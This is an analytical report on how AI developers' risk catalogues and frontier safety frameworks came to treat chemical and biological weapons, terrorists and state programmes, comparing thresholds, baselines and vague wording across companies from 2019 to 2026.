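# Bioweapons, state actors and terrorist use in AI developers' risk catalogues

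## How weapons of mass destruction entered AI risk catalogues

Companies that develop large AI models publish lists of the harms those models might cause. This report calls these lists risk catalogues, whatever their titles. In 2019 OpenAI warned that its newest model might produce fake news articles, spam and impersonation. By the end of 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had each adopted a policy on catastrophes that covered the possibility that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Terrorists and states appeared in these documents from early on, but for the first few years developers pictured them producing propaganda, and only later building weapons.

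### Forms of catalogue

Risk catalogues take different forms, which people often confuse when arguing about them. A research taxonomy classifies possible harms and binds nobody. A usage policy is a contract, set out in a developer's terms of service or model licence, that lists what users may not do. The developer can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected such policies from 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. He distinguishes them from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, which may list unsuitable uses but can't be enforced. Usage policies are also hard to enforce. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has few ways of learning what people do with it. Klyman also argues that these policies shift responsibility for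 harm from the company to the user.

A content-hazard list, used for testing or filtering, sorts the requests a model should refuse in enough detail that a person or program can grade the answers. One example is *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), published by an industry consortium that produces standard tests for AI. Its definition of terrorism covers Islamist and neo-Nazi groups as well as environmental and single-issue violence, but excludes non-violent campaigners and radical parties that run in democratic elections.

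A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer makes for itself. The developer names a few severe risks, sets a capability threshold for each (a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards), and states what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, which can include halting release or training. When it releases a model, it publishes a system card with its test results and a description of the safeguards. In a risk report, the developer uses such results to argue how much danger remains.

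A company that bans weapons development in its usage policy makes a rule for its customers but claims nothing about what its model can do. When a company sets a threshold for help with bioweapons, it claims that some model, perhaps a future one, could give that help, and it needs evidence for that claim.

### The basic vocabulary

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such as nerve gas, weaponised anthrax, a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material, and an atomic bomb. The grouping is older than AI and fits it awkwardly, because a language model supplies information, and lack of information is a bigger obstacle for some of these weapons than for others. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting the fissile material.

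Dual use means serving both peaceful and harmful ends. The usual example, given in the Frontier Model Forum's report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), is that the biological skill that makes a model useful for discovering drugs could also lower the barriers to a biological weapon. The same skill serves both ends, so a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous part and keep the rest. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

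Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other tools available. If a student needs two days to work out a chemistry problem with a search engine and a textbook, but half a day with a model, the uplift is the day and a half saved. The uplift is larger if the student would never have solved the problem without the model, and this kind of uplift is more worrying when the problem involves a weapon.

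Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what search engines, textbooks and rival models already make possible. A model that repeats a paragraph found in every university textbook adds almost no marginal risk, however alarming the paragraph is. The assessment depends heavily on the baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as unresolved. A developer that compares its model with the tools available on a fixed date has a consistent standard, but may hold back while competitors do not. If it compares the model with whatever is on the market, each release can look harmless compared with the last while the total risk grows.

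### Propaganda, fraud and bias, 2019 to 2021

The documents that brought weapons into the catalogues date from 2019 to 2024. Developers have since revised or replaced most of them, so they are evidence of where the category came from, not of any company's current position.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text a user supplies), but at first released only a small version. It listed several possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages until November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned during that period, and it already covers terrorism. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center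 on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism had trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They concluded that extremist groups could misuse the model to generate propaganda. The focus on persuasive text is unsurprising, since GPT-2 could do little more than write a passable news story.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has a short passage on threat actors. It ranks them by skill and resources, from people who might manage to build a malicious product up to "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded and often state-sponsored groups with long-term aims. To learn about the less skilled actors, OpenAI monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and computer fraud. It found a good deal of discussion of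 misuse after GPT-2 came out, but few experiments since then and no successful use. For the state-sponsored groups, it consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no discernible change in the groups' operations. The analysts thought language models might not be worth much investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text.

This was a marginal-risk argument before the term became common in AI policy, and its conclusion was reassuring. The misuses Brown and colleagues considered were misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexts for tricking people out of information. By 2020, then, the catalogue included hostile states as possible users of cheaply generated text.

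The fullest research taxonomy of the period came from DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people relate to a conversational machine
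- automation, access and environmental harms

The entries under malicious uses were disinformation, fraud and manipulation, surveillance and censorship, and the writing of harmful computer code. The heading of the entry on code included the word "weapons", but help with biology or chemistry had no category of its own. Weidinger and colleagues drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, so their list naturally emphasised the harms that researchers in those fields study. Biosecurity was a separate field, and few people in it had reason to look at a text generator in 2021.

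### GPT-4 and the comparison with search engines

That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 gave "proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons" its own section. It was one of about a dozen sections, and the others covered topics such as invented facts, harmful content, bias, disinformation, privacy, hacking and economic effects. Before the release, OpenAI had brought in outside specialists as red teamers, people who try to get harmful results out of a system in order to report them. Some of them tested the model on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

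The red teamers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the risk came from the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts. Individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training were most likely to benefit. OpenAI also noted that, besides information, a weapon-maker would still need equipment and materials that export controls and licences make hard to get. Many of the model's answers were too vague to use, or contained errors that would have delayed a weapon-maker.

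The comparison was weak evidence. OpenAI didn't report how many people took part or how long each search took. The testers were experts, although the concern was about novices, and they timed only reading and desk research, not making anything. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose. Still, the method of giving people the same task with and without the model and comparing the results remained in use.

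Four months later Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, reported on more than 150 hours of similar work with biosecurity specialists. It judged that models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than internet access alone would, and that this effect was probably small but growing fairly fast. Anthropic gave more weight to the growth than to the current size of the effect. The first frontier safety framework appeared two months later.

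### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It modelled the policy's numbered safety levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. The policy covered only catastrophic risk, not toxic speech, bias or everyday misinformation. It divided catastrophic risk into deliberate misuse and destructive behaviour by a model acting against its designers' intent. Its stock example of misuse was terrorists or state actors making bioweapons. Marginal risk separated the second safety level from the third. A model stayed at the second level if the instructions it could give on bioweapons were unreliable or went no further than what a search engine would find. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks belonged at the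 third level and needed stronger protection.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. A model that still rated high or critical after safeguards could not be released. The persuasion category returned to the concern about propaganda raised over GPT-2, now at a scale that might count as catastrophic. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. That first version omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which suggests that biology, rather than CBRN as a whole, was driving the concern.

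A few days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework, to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments left the choice of risks and thresholds largely to the companies. The governments at the summit were more specific in their ministerial statement, which named helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons as a possible severe risk.

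*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, updated in December 2025, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Eleven listed biological or chemical weapons in some form. The exception was Cohere, a Canadian developer, whose policy dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Limiting policies to catastrophic risks was common but not universal even among the other eleven, since Nvidia, the chip maker, listed unlawful discrimination at scale alongside CBRN.

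The Frontier Model Forum explains the narrowing by four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: heightened marginal risk, severe and large-scale harm, a credible pathway to that harm, and effects too fast or too permanent to correct. Weapons that can kill thousands of people meet the conditions of scale and permanence almost by definition, while insulting answers and biased loan decisions fail them however common they are. The criteria therefore partly determined the selection, though it is still open to argument whether the marginal risk is real and the pathway credible. The Forum's standard for credibility is low. An unlikely risk can qualify, and the Forum concedes that developers have only limited evidence about the pathways. A weapon's inclusion in a framework thus reflects how bad the outcome would be more than how likely the developer thinks it is.

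Weapons of mass destruction were also a politically convenient risk to list, because governments with very different views on offensive speech agree that such weapons are dangerous. The Forum notes that international law and norms on such risks may already exist. A company operating in many countries can write one policy on bioweapons far more easily than one on acceptable political content.

### The older harms and AIR 2024

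The harms on the 2019 and 2021 lists remained in usage policies after the frameworks appeared, and they came up there far more often than weapons did. Of the 30 policies that Klyman had gathered by April 2024, 26 explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation and 26 banned harassment. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children appeared in 21 each. Only seven policies explicitly banned weapons content: those of AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Google was not among the seven, but a month later it published a framework with biosecurity as one of its four domains.

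The figure of seven makes the developers look more careless than they were, because Klyman counted a category only where a policy used nearly the same words for it. All 30 policies banned illegal content, which would cover most weapon-making. Still, developers were naming the harms they expected to encounter regularly, and Klyman suspects that political and reputational worries shaped the lists as much as any assessment of harm.

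Usage policies that did mention weapons listed them among many other prohibited things. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reprints passages from two policies of the time. Neither passage distinguishes biological weapons from firearms. OpenAI put "weapons development" under activities with a high risk of physical harm, next to a heading on fraud and deception that included disinformation. Anthropic's clause on violent content prohibited promoting terrorism, and its clause on illegal or highly regulated goods prohibited designing or distributing weapons, explosives and dangerous materials.

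*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the most systematic comparison of company policies with government rules. Its researchers read 16 policies from nine developers and eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, line by line and without using language models. They extracted every risk that a document explicitly mentioned and grouped the results from the bottom up, which gave 314 specific risks in 45 categories, with 16 broader categories and four top-level ones above them. Taken together, the company policies covered more kinds of risk than the government rules did. The mandatory provisions of the EU's AI Act covered only 7 of the 45 categories, or 23 when combined with the Act's non-binding recitals and the EU's data protection law. However, no company policy in the sample prohibited uses of AI that undermine workers, which the American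 executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, had warned against.

"Weapon Usage & Development" and "Supporting Malicious Organized Groups" are two of the six categories under violence and extremism, which also include the depiction of violence and the celebration of suffering. Neither is among the seven categories that company policies mention most often, such as privacy violations, harassment and child sexual abuse, or the seven they mention least. The categories common to all three jurisdictions cover subjects such as automated decisions, privacy, discrimination and professional advice, but not weapons or terrorism, although the American order did cover violence and extremism.

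Two features of the method limit what one can read into that middling position. First, the number of entries on a subject is a poor guide to the level of concern about it. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* multiplied kinds of privacy violation by kinds of data, and kinds of discrimination by protected traits, so these two subjects account for 132 of the 314 risks, about 42 percent. Second, and more importantly, the paper excluded frontier safety frameworks. This was reasonable, because it aimed to compare prohibitions on users with binding law, and a framework governs the developer's own decisions. But biological risk had become a leading concern in those frameworks, so a reader who took the paper as a picture of what companies feared most in 2024 would miss bioweapons almost entirely.

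The test built on the taxonomy has the same issue. For *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,694 prompts covering the 314 risks and measured how often 22 models refused them. The best model refused 89 percent on average and the worst 15 percent. These averages give no special weight to refusals to help with weapons, and refusals show little about what a model could do for someone who got past them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the test uses only single exchanges with a model in isolation, and that its designers do not discuss how a score translates into risk in deployment.

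Usage policies and frameworks also changed independently of each other, most clearly in OpenAI's handling of military use. OpenAI published the beta framework, with CBRN among its four categories, on 18 December 2023. On 10 January 2024 it issued a new usage policy that dropped the ban on "military and warfare". According to press reports that Klyman cites, the change was meant to make partnerships with armed forces easier. The new policy still banned weapons, and OpenAI was still one of Klyman's seven developers in April.

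## How current frameworks define catastrophic misuse

A usage policy can simply ban weapons development, but a frontier safety framework needs enough detail for the company to decide later whether a particular model has reached the threshold. An entry on mass-casualty weapons has to specify who the attacker is, what help the model gives, how much harm would follow, and, as a baseline, what the attacker could have done without the model. Large American developers describe the attacker and the help in similar terms, but they are vaguer about the harm and disagree about the baseline.

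### The admission test

The Frontier Model Forum uses four features (marginal risk, severity, a credible pathway, and speed or permanence) to decide which risks to include. Its example of heightened marginal risk is low-skilled people building chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. There is no agreed figure for severity. The Forum suggests severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and cites Britain's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

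The Forum doesn't mention bias or toxic speech, but applying the test to them shows why most frameworks leave them out. Toxic speech fails on marginal risk and severity, because people who want to post abuse can do so without a language model and no single message does damage on the scale of the Risk Register. Bias comes closer to passing, since a model that helps decide loans or job applications for millions of people could do very large damage in total, and it takes little speculation to see how a skewed model leads to a refused loan. But bias fails on speed and permanence. The harm builds up over many decisions, so auditors have time to find it and the company can correct the model, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading. Nvidia does list unlawful discrimination at scale, which suggests that a company can weigh these conditions differently.

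The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a stricter test with five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with tools like those available in 2021. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, about ten times the Forum's economic figure. The measurability criterion, which the Forum does not have, allows a company to leave a grave danger off its main list because no good test for it exists yet.

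OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion alongside CBRN weapons. OpenAI dropped it from the 2025 version, arguing that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He accepts that persuasion calls partly for a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also points out that the old top threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on what it told them, which would be a serious harm.

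The law has since widened the list again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework covered CBRN risks as a whole, as well as harmful manipulation. OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

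### Kinds of threshold and the focus on non-experts

Once a company includes a risk in its framework, it has to choose what to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out four options.

- A **risk threshold** caps the likelihood and severity of a harm, for example a stated chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. It measures what people actually care about, but the estimates behind it are complex and very uncertain.
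- An **outcome-based threshold** describes a scenario, such as a non-expert making a bioweapon with AI help, and asks how far the model would bring an attacker towards it. Realistic scenarios are hard to write and hard to test.
- A **capability threshold** names something the model can do that would matter in such a scenario.
- A **compute threshold** limits the computing power that goes into training. Anyone with the training records can check it, but it measures processing power whether or not the model knows any biology.

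Most developers chose capability thresholds for biology as a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and tracks risk better than computing power does. However, a model can cross the threshold before anyone has shown that an attack has become more likely. The Forum accepts this and recommends treating the threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or stronger safeguards, since information alone may not be enough for an attacker who also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

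Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release. The company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Each framework therefore relies on the company's judgement of both the model and its safeguards.

The Forum regarded the biological thresholds that its six members had published by May 2025 as slight variations on a single threshold. A model crosses it by significantly enabling people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. This shared focus on beginners makes sense because a trained virologist already has much of the knowledge that a model could supply, so a beginner could gain more. Beginners are also far more numerous. Anthropic explains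 in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its concern about this kind of help involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. Testing is also more practical, because a study that compares people working with and without a model does not require biosafety experts.

There is less agreement about experts. The Forum found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled attackers. Several companies had further thresholds for people with doctorates, or for moderately resourced state programmes, working on novel weapons. The Forum's example is a trained biologist whom a model helps to create a dangerous new pathogen more effectively, a case that a framework limited to novices would not cover.

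### The wording of six companies

The table breaks the main thresholds into their four parts. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, and OpenAI's comes from its 2025 framework. OpenAI's text may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting it after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon comes from the Forum's May 2025 compilation. Such a compilation goes out of date quickly, since Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

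| Developer and threshold | Attacker | Help from the model | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (2026) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" them create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None in the threshold |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (2026) | "a well-resourced team" | Substitute for "scarce human expertise", from design to deployment | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | "the best AI models as of 2023" |
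| OpenAI, High (2025) | "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | More frequent terror attacks; thousands dead or gravely injured counts as severe | "tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | "an expert", or no human at all | Develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel threat unaided | "millions of deaths" possible | None in the threshold |
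| Google DeepMind (2025) | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "a mass casualty event" | None in the threshold |
| Meta (2025) | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Enough ability to succeed at "complex chemical and biological workflows" | Catastrophic scenarios, described separately | Existing tools, including rival models |
| Microsoft, Critical (2025) | "a low-skilled actor", or an expert for novel threats | "significantly lowers the barriers" to a known threat | No figure | Current tools, including open-weight models |
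| Amazon (2025) | "a non-subject matter expert" | "expert-level, interactive instruction" to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | No figure | "other publicly available research or tools" |

The attackers in the second column differ in what they lack. Google DeepMind's attacker lacks resources, and Amazon's lacks expertise. A microbiology postgraduate with no money fits Google DeepMind's wording but not Amazon's, and the reverse is true of a wealthy group with no scientists.

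A "novice" in these frameworks is more skilled than the word suggests. OpenAI applies it to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Microsoft would call such a graduate medium-skilled. It gives a High rating to models that meaningfully help that person with a known weapon, and reserves Critical for models that significantly lower the barriers for people with less training. OpenAI's and Microsoft's High levels therefore describe nearly the same capability.

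The companies differ more over how much of the attack the model has to help with. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a weapon, while Amazon's and Anthropic's also require deploying it. A model that helped a beginner make an agent but not release it would cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold used to be lower. Its 2025 wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with any one of the three was enough. Amazon's threshold also requires that a beginner succeed "reliably", so occasional success would not meet it.

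Of the six developers, only OpenAI attaches casualty figures to its thresholds. Google DeepMind's "mass casualty event" could mean dozens of deaths or millions. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a reference point and quotes an estimate that it caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. That is more than a thousand times the low end of OpenAI's range for severe harm, but close to the "millions of deaths" that OpenAI associates with its Critical level.

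The baseline, shown in the last column, has the largest practical effect. Suppose a company builds a model in 2026 that gives a beginner no more help than a rival's model already on sale. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before such models were widely available, so the new model may count as a large increase in what the beginner can do. Meta's approach takes other frontier models into account, so under it the new model adds nothing. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for known weapons also had a fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Its July 2026 threshold for known weapons omits both the date and the year of effort.

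Even with a fixed baseline, a company must still decide what to do once a competitor has released an equally capable system. As of mid-2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards in that case if it could confirm that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledged the change, and stayed more protective than the competitor. Google warned that it might adopt some measures only if others did too. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will determine the pace of development.

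### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why the company set thresholds for known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons. The first danger is that "individuals or small groups with limited resources" use a model to help them obtain such a weapon and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic has in mind people who already attempt mass murder, for various motives, and who might kill many more with such a weapon. It argues that a capable enough model could raise novices to the level of experts.

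CB-2 concerns "moderately resourced threat actors", such as teams with expert backing, who create or obtain novel weapons and deploy them. The damage could go "far beyond those of past catastrophes in this category such as COVID-19". The model would act more like a team of world-class specialists helping with hypotheses and design than like a tutor. Anthropic is mainly concerned about moderately resourced weapons programmes. International agreements prohibit these programmes, but Anthropic believes some operate in secret. It would consider smaller groups and individuals only if models became capable enough to help them with such work.

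Anthropic calls CB-2 an inherently uncertain threat model and finds it hard to connect to tests. In February, it had not worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most. Such a category might well fail OpenAI's criteria because it is hard to measure, but Anthropic keeps it because the possible damage is so large.

In May 2026 the company rewrote the threshold, and the new version is easier to apply. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work, from design through to dissemination, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading experts. The scarcity of these experts is currently the main obstacle to novel weapons. Anthropic explains the terms in footnotes to the July policy. A small number could be hundreds, and a well-resourced team could be a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates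 of leading universities. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and "catastrophic" to consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

The revision also reduced the damage required, from far beyond that of COVID-19 in February's description to the same scale in July's threshold. In 2025 the threshold referred to "moderately resourced state programs". The current threshold mentions no state, and a rich private group could afford the budget it gives as an example. The policy mentions states later, under the automation of research, where Anthropic recommends that developers guard even against teams backed by the most capable governments.

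### Radiological, nuclear and chemical weapons

Until 2026 Anthropic's thresholds covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Anthropic now sets radiological and nuclear weapons aside "for the time being" because knowledge would speed up the making of chemical and biological weapons much more, while access to materials limits the making of the other two. The change applies to its risk analysis. Its usage policy still prohibits all four, and Anthropic continues to work with the US Department of Energy on modelling nuclear risks.

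Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones because a pathogen can spread from person to person, so one release could cause a pandemic. It believes chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, and the earlier attacks would give the authorities a chance to detect them. Anthropic therefore focuses for now on biological threats with pandemic potential, where a model might supply knowledge and skill that attackers lack, but it continues to examine chemical threats.

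OpenAI made similar choices a year earlier. It tracks biological and chemical weapons as one category, but prioritizes biological tests and applies their results to the whole category, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. This approach could miss a model with unusual ability in chemistry but ordinary ability in biology. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", its term for an area that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for full tracking. If a model showed dangerous ability in this area, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, though it notes that classified information complicates this work.

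In their 2025 wording, Amazon and Microsoft each kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single threshold, which has the advantage of covering all four. But these weapons differ greatly in difficulty and in the number of people they could kill. A model crosses Amazon's threshold as soon as it gives enough help with the easiest of them, so an outsider who knows that a model has crossed it learns little about the danger of a pandemic.

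The scarcity of materials is the best reason for leaving nuclear weapons out, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI's research category includes accelerating access to a nuclear threat, and doing so undetected, as well as developing one. If a model could help an attacker obtain materials or avoid detection, scarcity would offer less protection than Anthropic assumes.

### The assessment of twelve frameworks

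In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible for decisions and checks.

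The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural when a young field is compared with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. This figure is more informative than the median because it includes only commitments that at least one company has already made.

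The gap between the median score and the score for the best practices combined was widest in governance (20 against 75 percent) and narrowest in risk analysis (17 against 39 percent). The researchers suggest one reason is that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, such as making a senior executive responsible for risk, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks are still being developed. If so, companies have less excuse for weak oversight than for vague thresholds.

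Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside usual categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. Companies also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in their rules for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could lower standards together if they measure their risk against competitors'.

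The researchers acknowledge that the scores depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality, involve subjective judgement, and cannot show whether a company does what it has written. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the assessors, including its lead author, Siméon Campos. The results predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the company's score of 34 percent doesn't describe the current version.

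### Words without a measure

Most of the thresholds in the table depend on the word "significantly" or a substitute, "meaningful" or "material", and no company there attaches a number to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the wording of OpenAI's High level leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or all of them. Among ten thousand would-be attackers, the first reading means one success and the second means ten thousand. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about the word, that this makes companies hard to compare, and that an agreed definition might help.

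Anthropic set a working threshold for stronger safeguards in one trial, which gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The threshold was 2.8 times the score of people who had only the internet. This is more definite than "significantly", but the score measures the quality of a written plan, and nobody knows how a plan 2.8 times better translates into working weapons.

"Catastrophic" is defined even more loosely. Apart from the footnote on novel weapons, Anthropic uses the term in its "plain meaning", which it describes as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Taken literally, that would exclude almost any chemical attack, yet Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers chemical weapons. Where laws define the term with specific figures, Anthropic addresses those laws in separate compliance documents.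 Anthropic never specified a measure for "moderately resourced" in its thresholds before replacing the term with "well-resourced".

Developers defend the open wording mainly by saying that the technology changes fast. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. When it dropped its fixed tests in 2024, it said that a test chosen in advance may miss a new danger or signal one too early. It later concluded that fixed lists of safeguards were also too rigid. It now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. It admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would like outside bodies to judge these arguments eventually.

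This is a reasonable defence of leaving the tests unspecified, because a test that beginners and models found hard in 2023 may be useless by 2026, but it is a poor reason to leave the harm unspecified. Progress in AI doesn't affect how many deaths a company regards as catastrophic, and OpenAI named a figure in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 footnotes also show that a developer can describe an attacker's budget and training without knowing what the next model can do.

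The law gives companies another reason to be cautious about precise wording. California's act requires large developers to publish a framework, and breaching it can bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be easier to hold a company to a promise to act when a model enabled one novice in a hundred than to a promise to act when the model's help became "significant".

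## The stated route from AI help to mass casualties, and estimates of its likelihood

A capability threshold for weapons makes sense only if a model's help could lead to many deaths. The generic route to that outcome has seven steps, and the attack fails if any one of them fails. Someone must want to kill a large number of people, choose a biological or chemical weapon over a gun or a bomb, make a plan, obtain materials, produce the weapon, release it so that it does harm, and avoid detection throughout.

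Developers expect AI to matter mainly in the middle stages of the route to mass casualties. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether a model helps people come up with ideas, acquire materials and equipment, design the weapon and solve production problems, and release the weapon. It adds that a realistic assessment has to count existing protections along this route, many of which have nothing to do with AI developers.

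### Anthropic's account and verdicts

Anthropic gave the fullest public account of this chain in its February 2026 risk report. The company acknowledges that terrorists have rarely used biological and chemical weapons, and with limited casualties, but it treats even a modest increase in the risk as a high priority because robust defences are hard to build and an attack might come without warning. The share of the damage attributable to AI would depend on how much the model had helped the attacker and what the attacker would have done without it.

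Much of Anthropic's case for its safeguards assumes that producing a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers from a model over "weeks if not months". If that is right, someone who gets past the safeguards once, or gets only degraded answers, gains little, and Anthropic can concentrate on preventing sustained help. Anthropic admits that a non-expert might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, and it has no confident view on whether that would work. If it did, Anthropic's classifiers would still block many dangerous requests, but Anthropic would be less confident in the protection. The assumption is plausible for a long laboratory project, but because it also makes Anthropic's safeguards look their best, it deserves more evidence than Anthropic offers.

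Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It thinks its weaker models could not help an attacker much even without strong safeguards. Its stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable, might already meet the CB-1 threshold, and for them the low rating depends on safeguards. Anthropic says it can't be more definite about how much these models would help an attacker because it does not know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing), and its tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

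Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". A catastrophe would require a well-resourced team to attempt such a weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. The rating also depends on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give such a team meaningful help. Anthropic put no number on "low" or "very low", so readers cannot compare either rating with the forecasts below or tell how much higher one risk is than the other.

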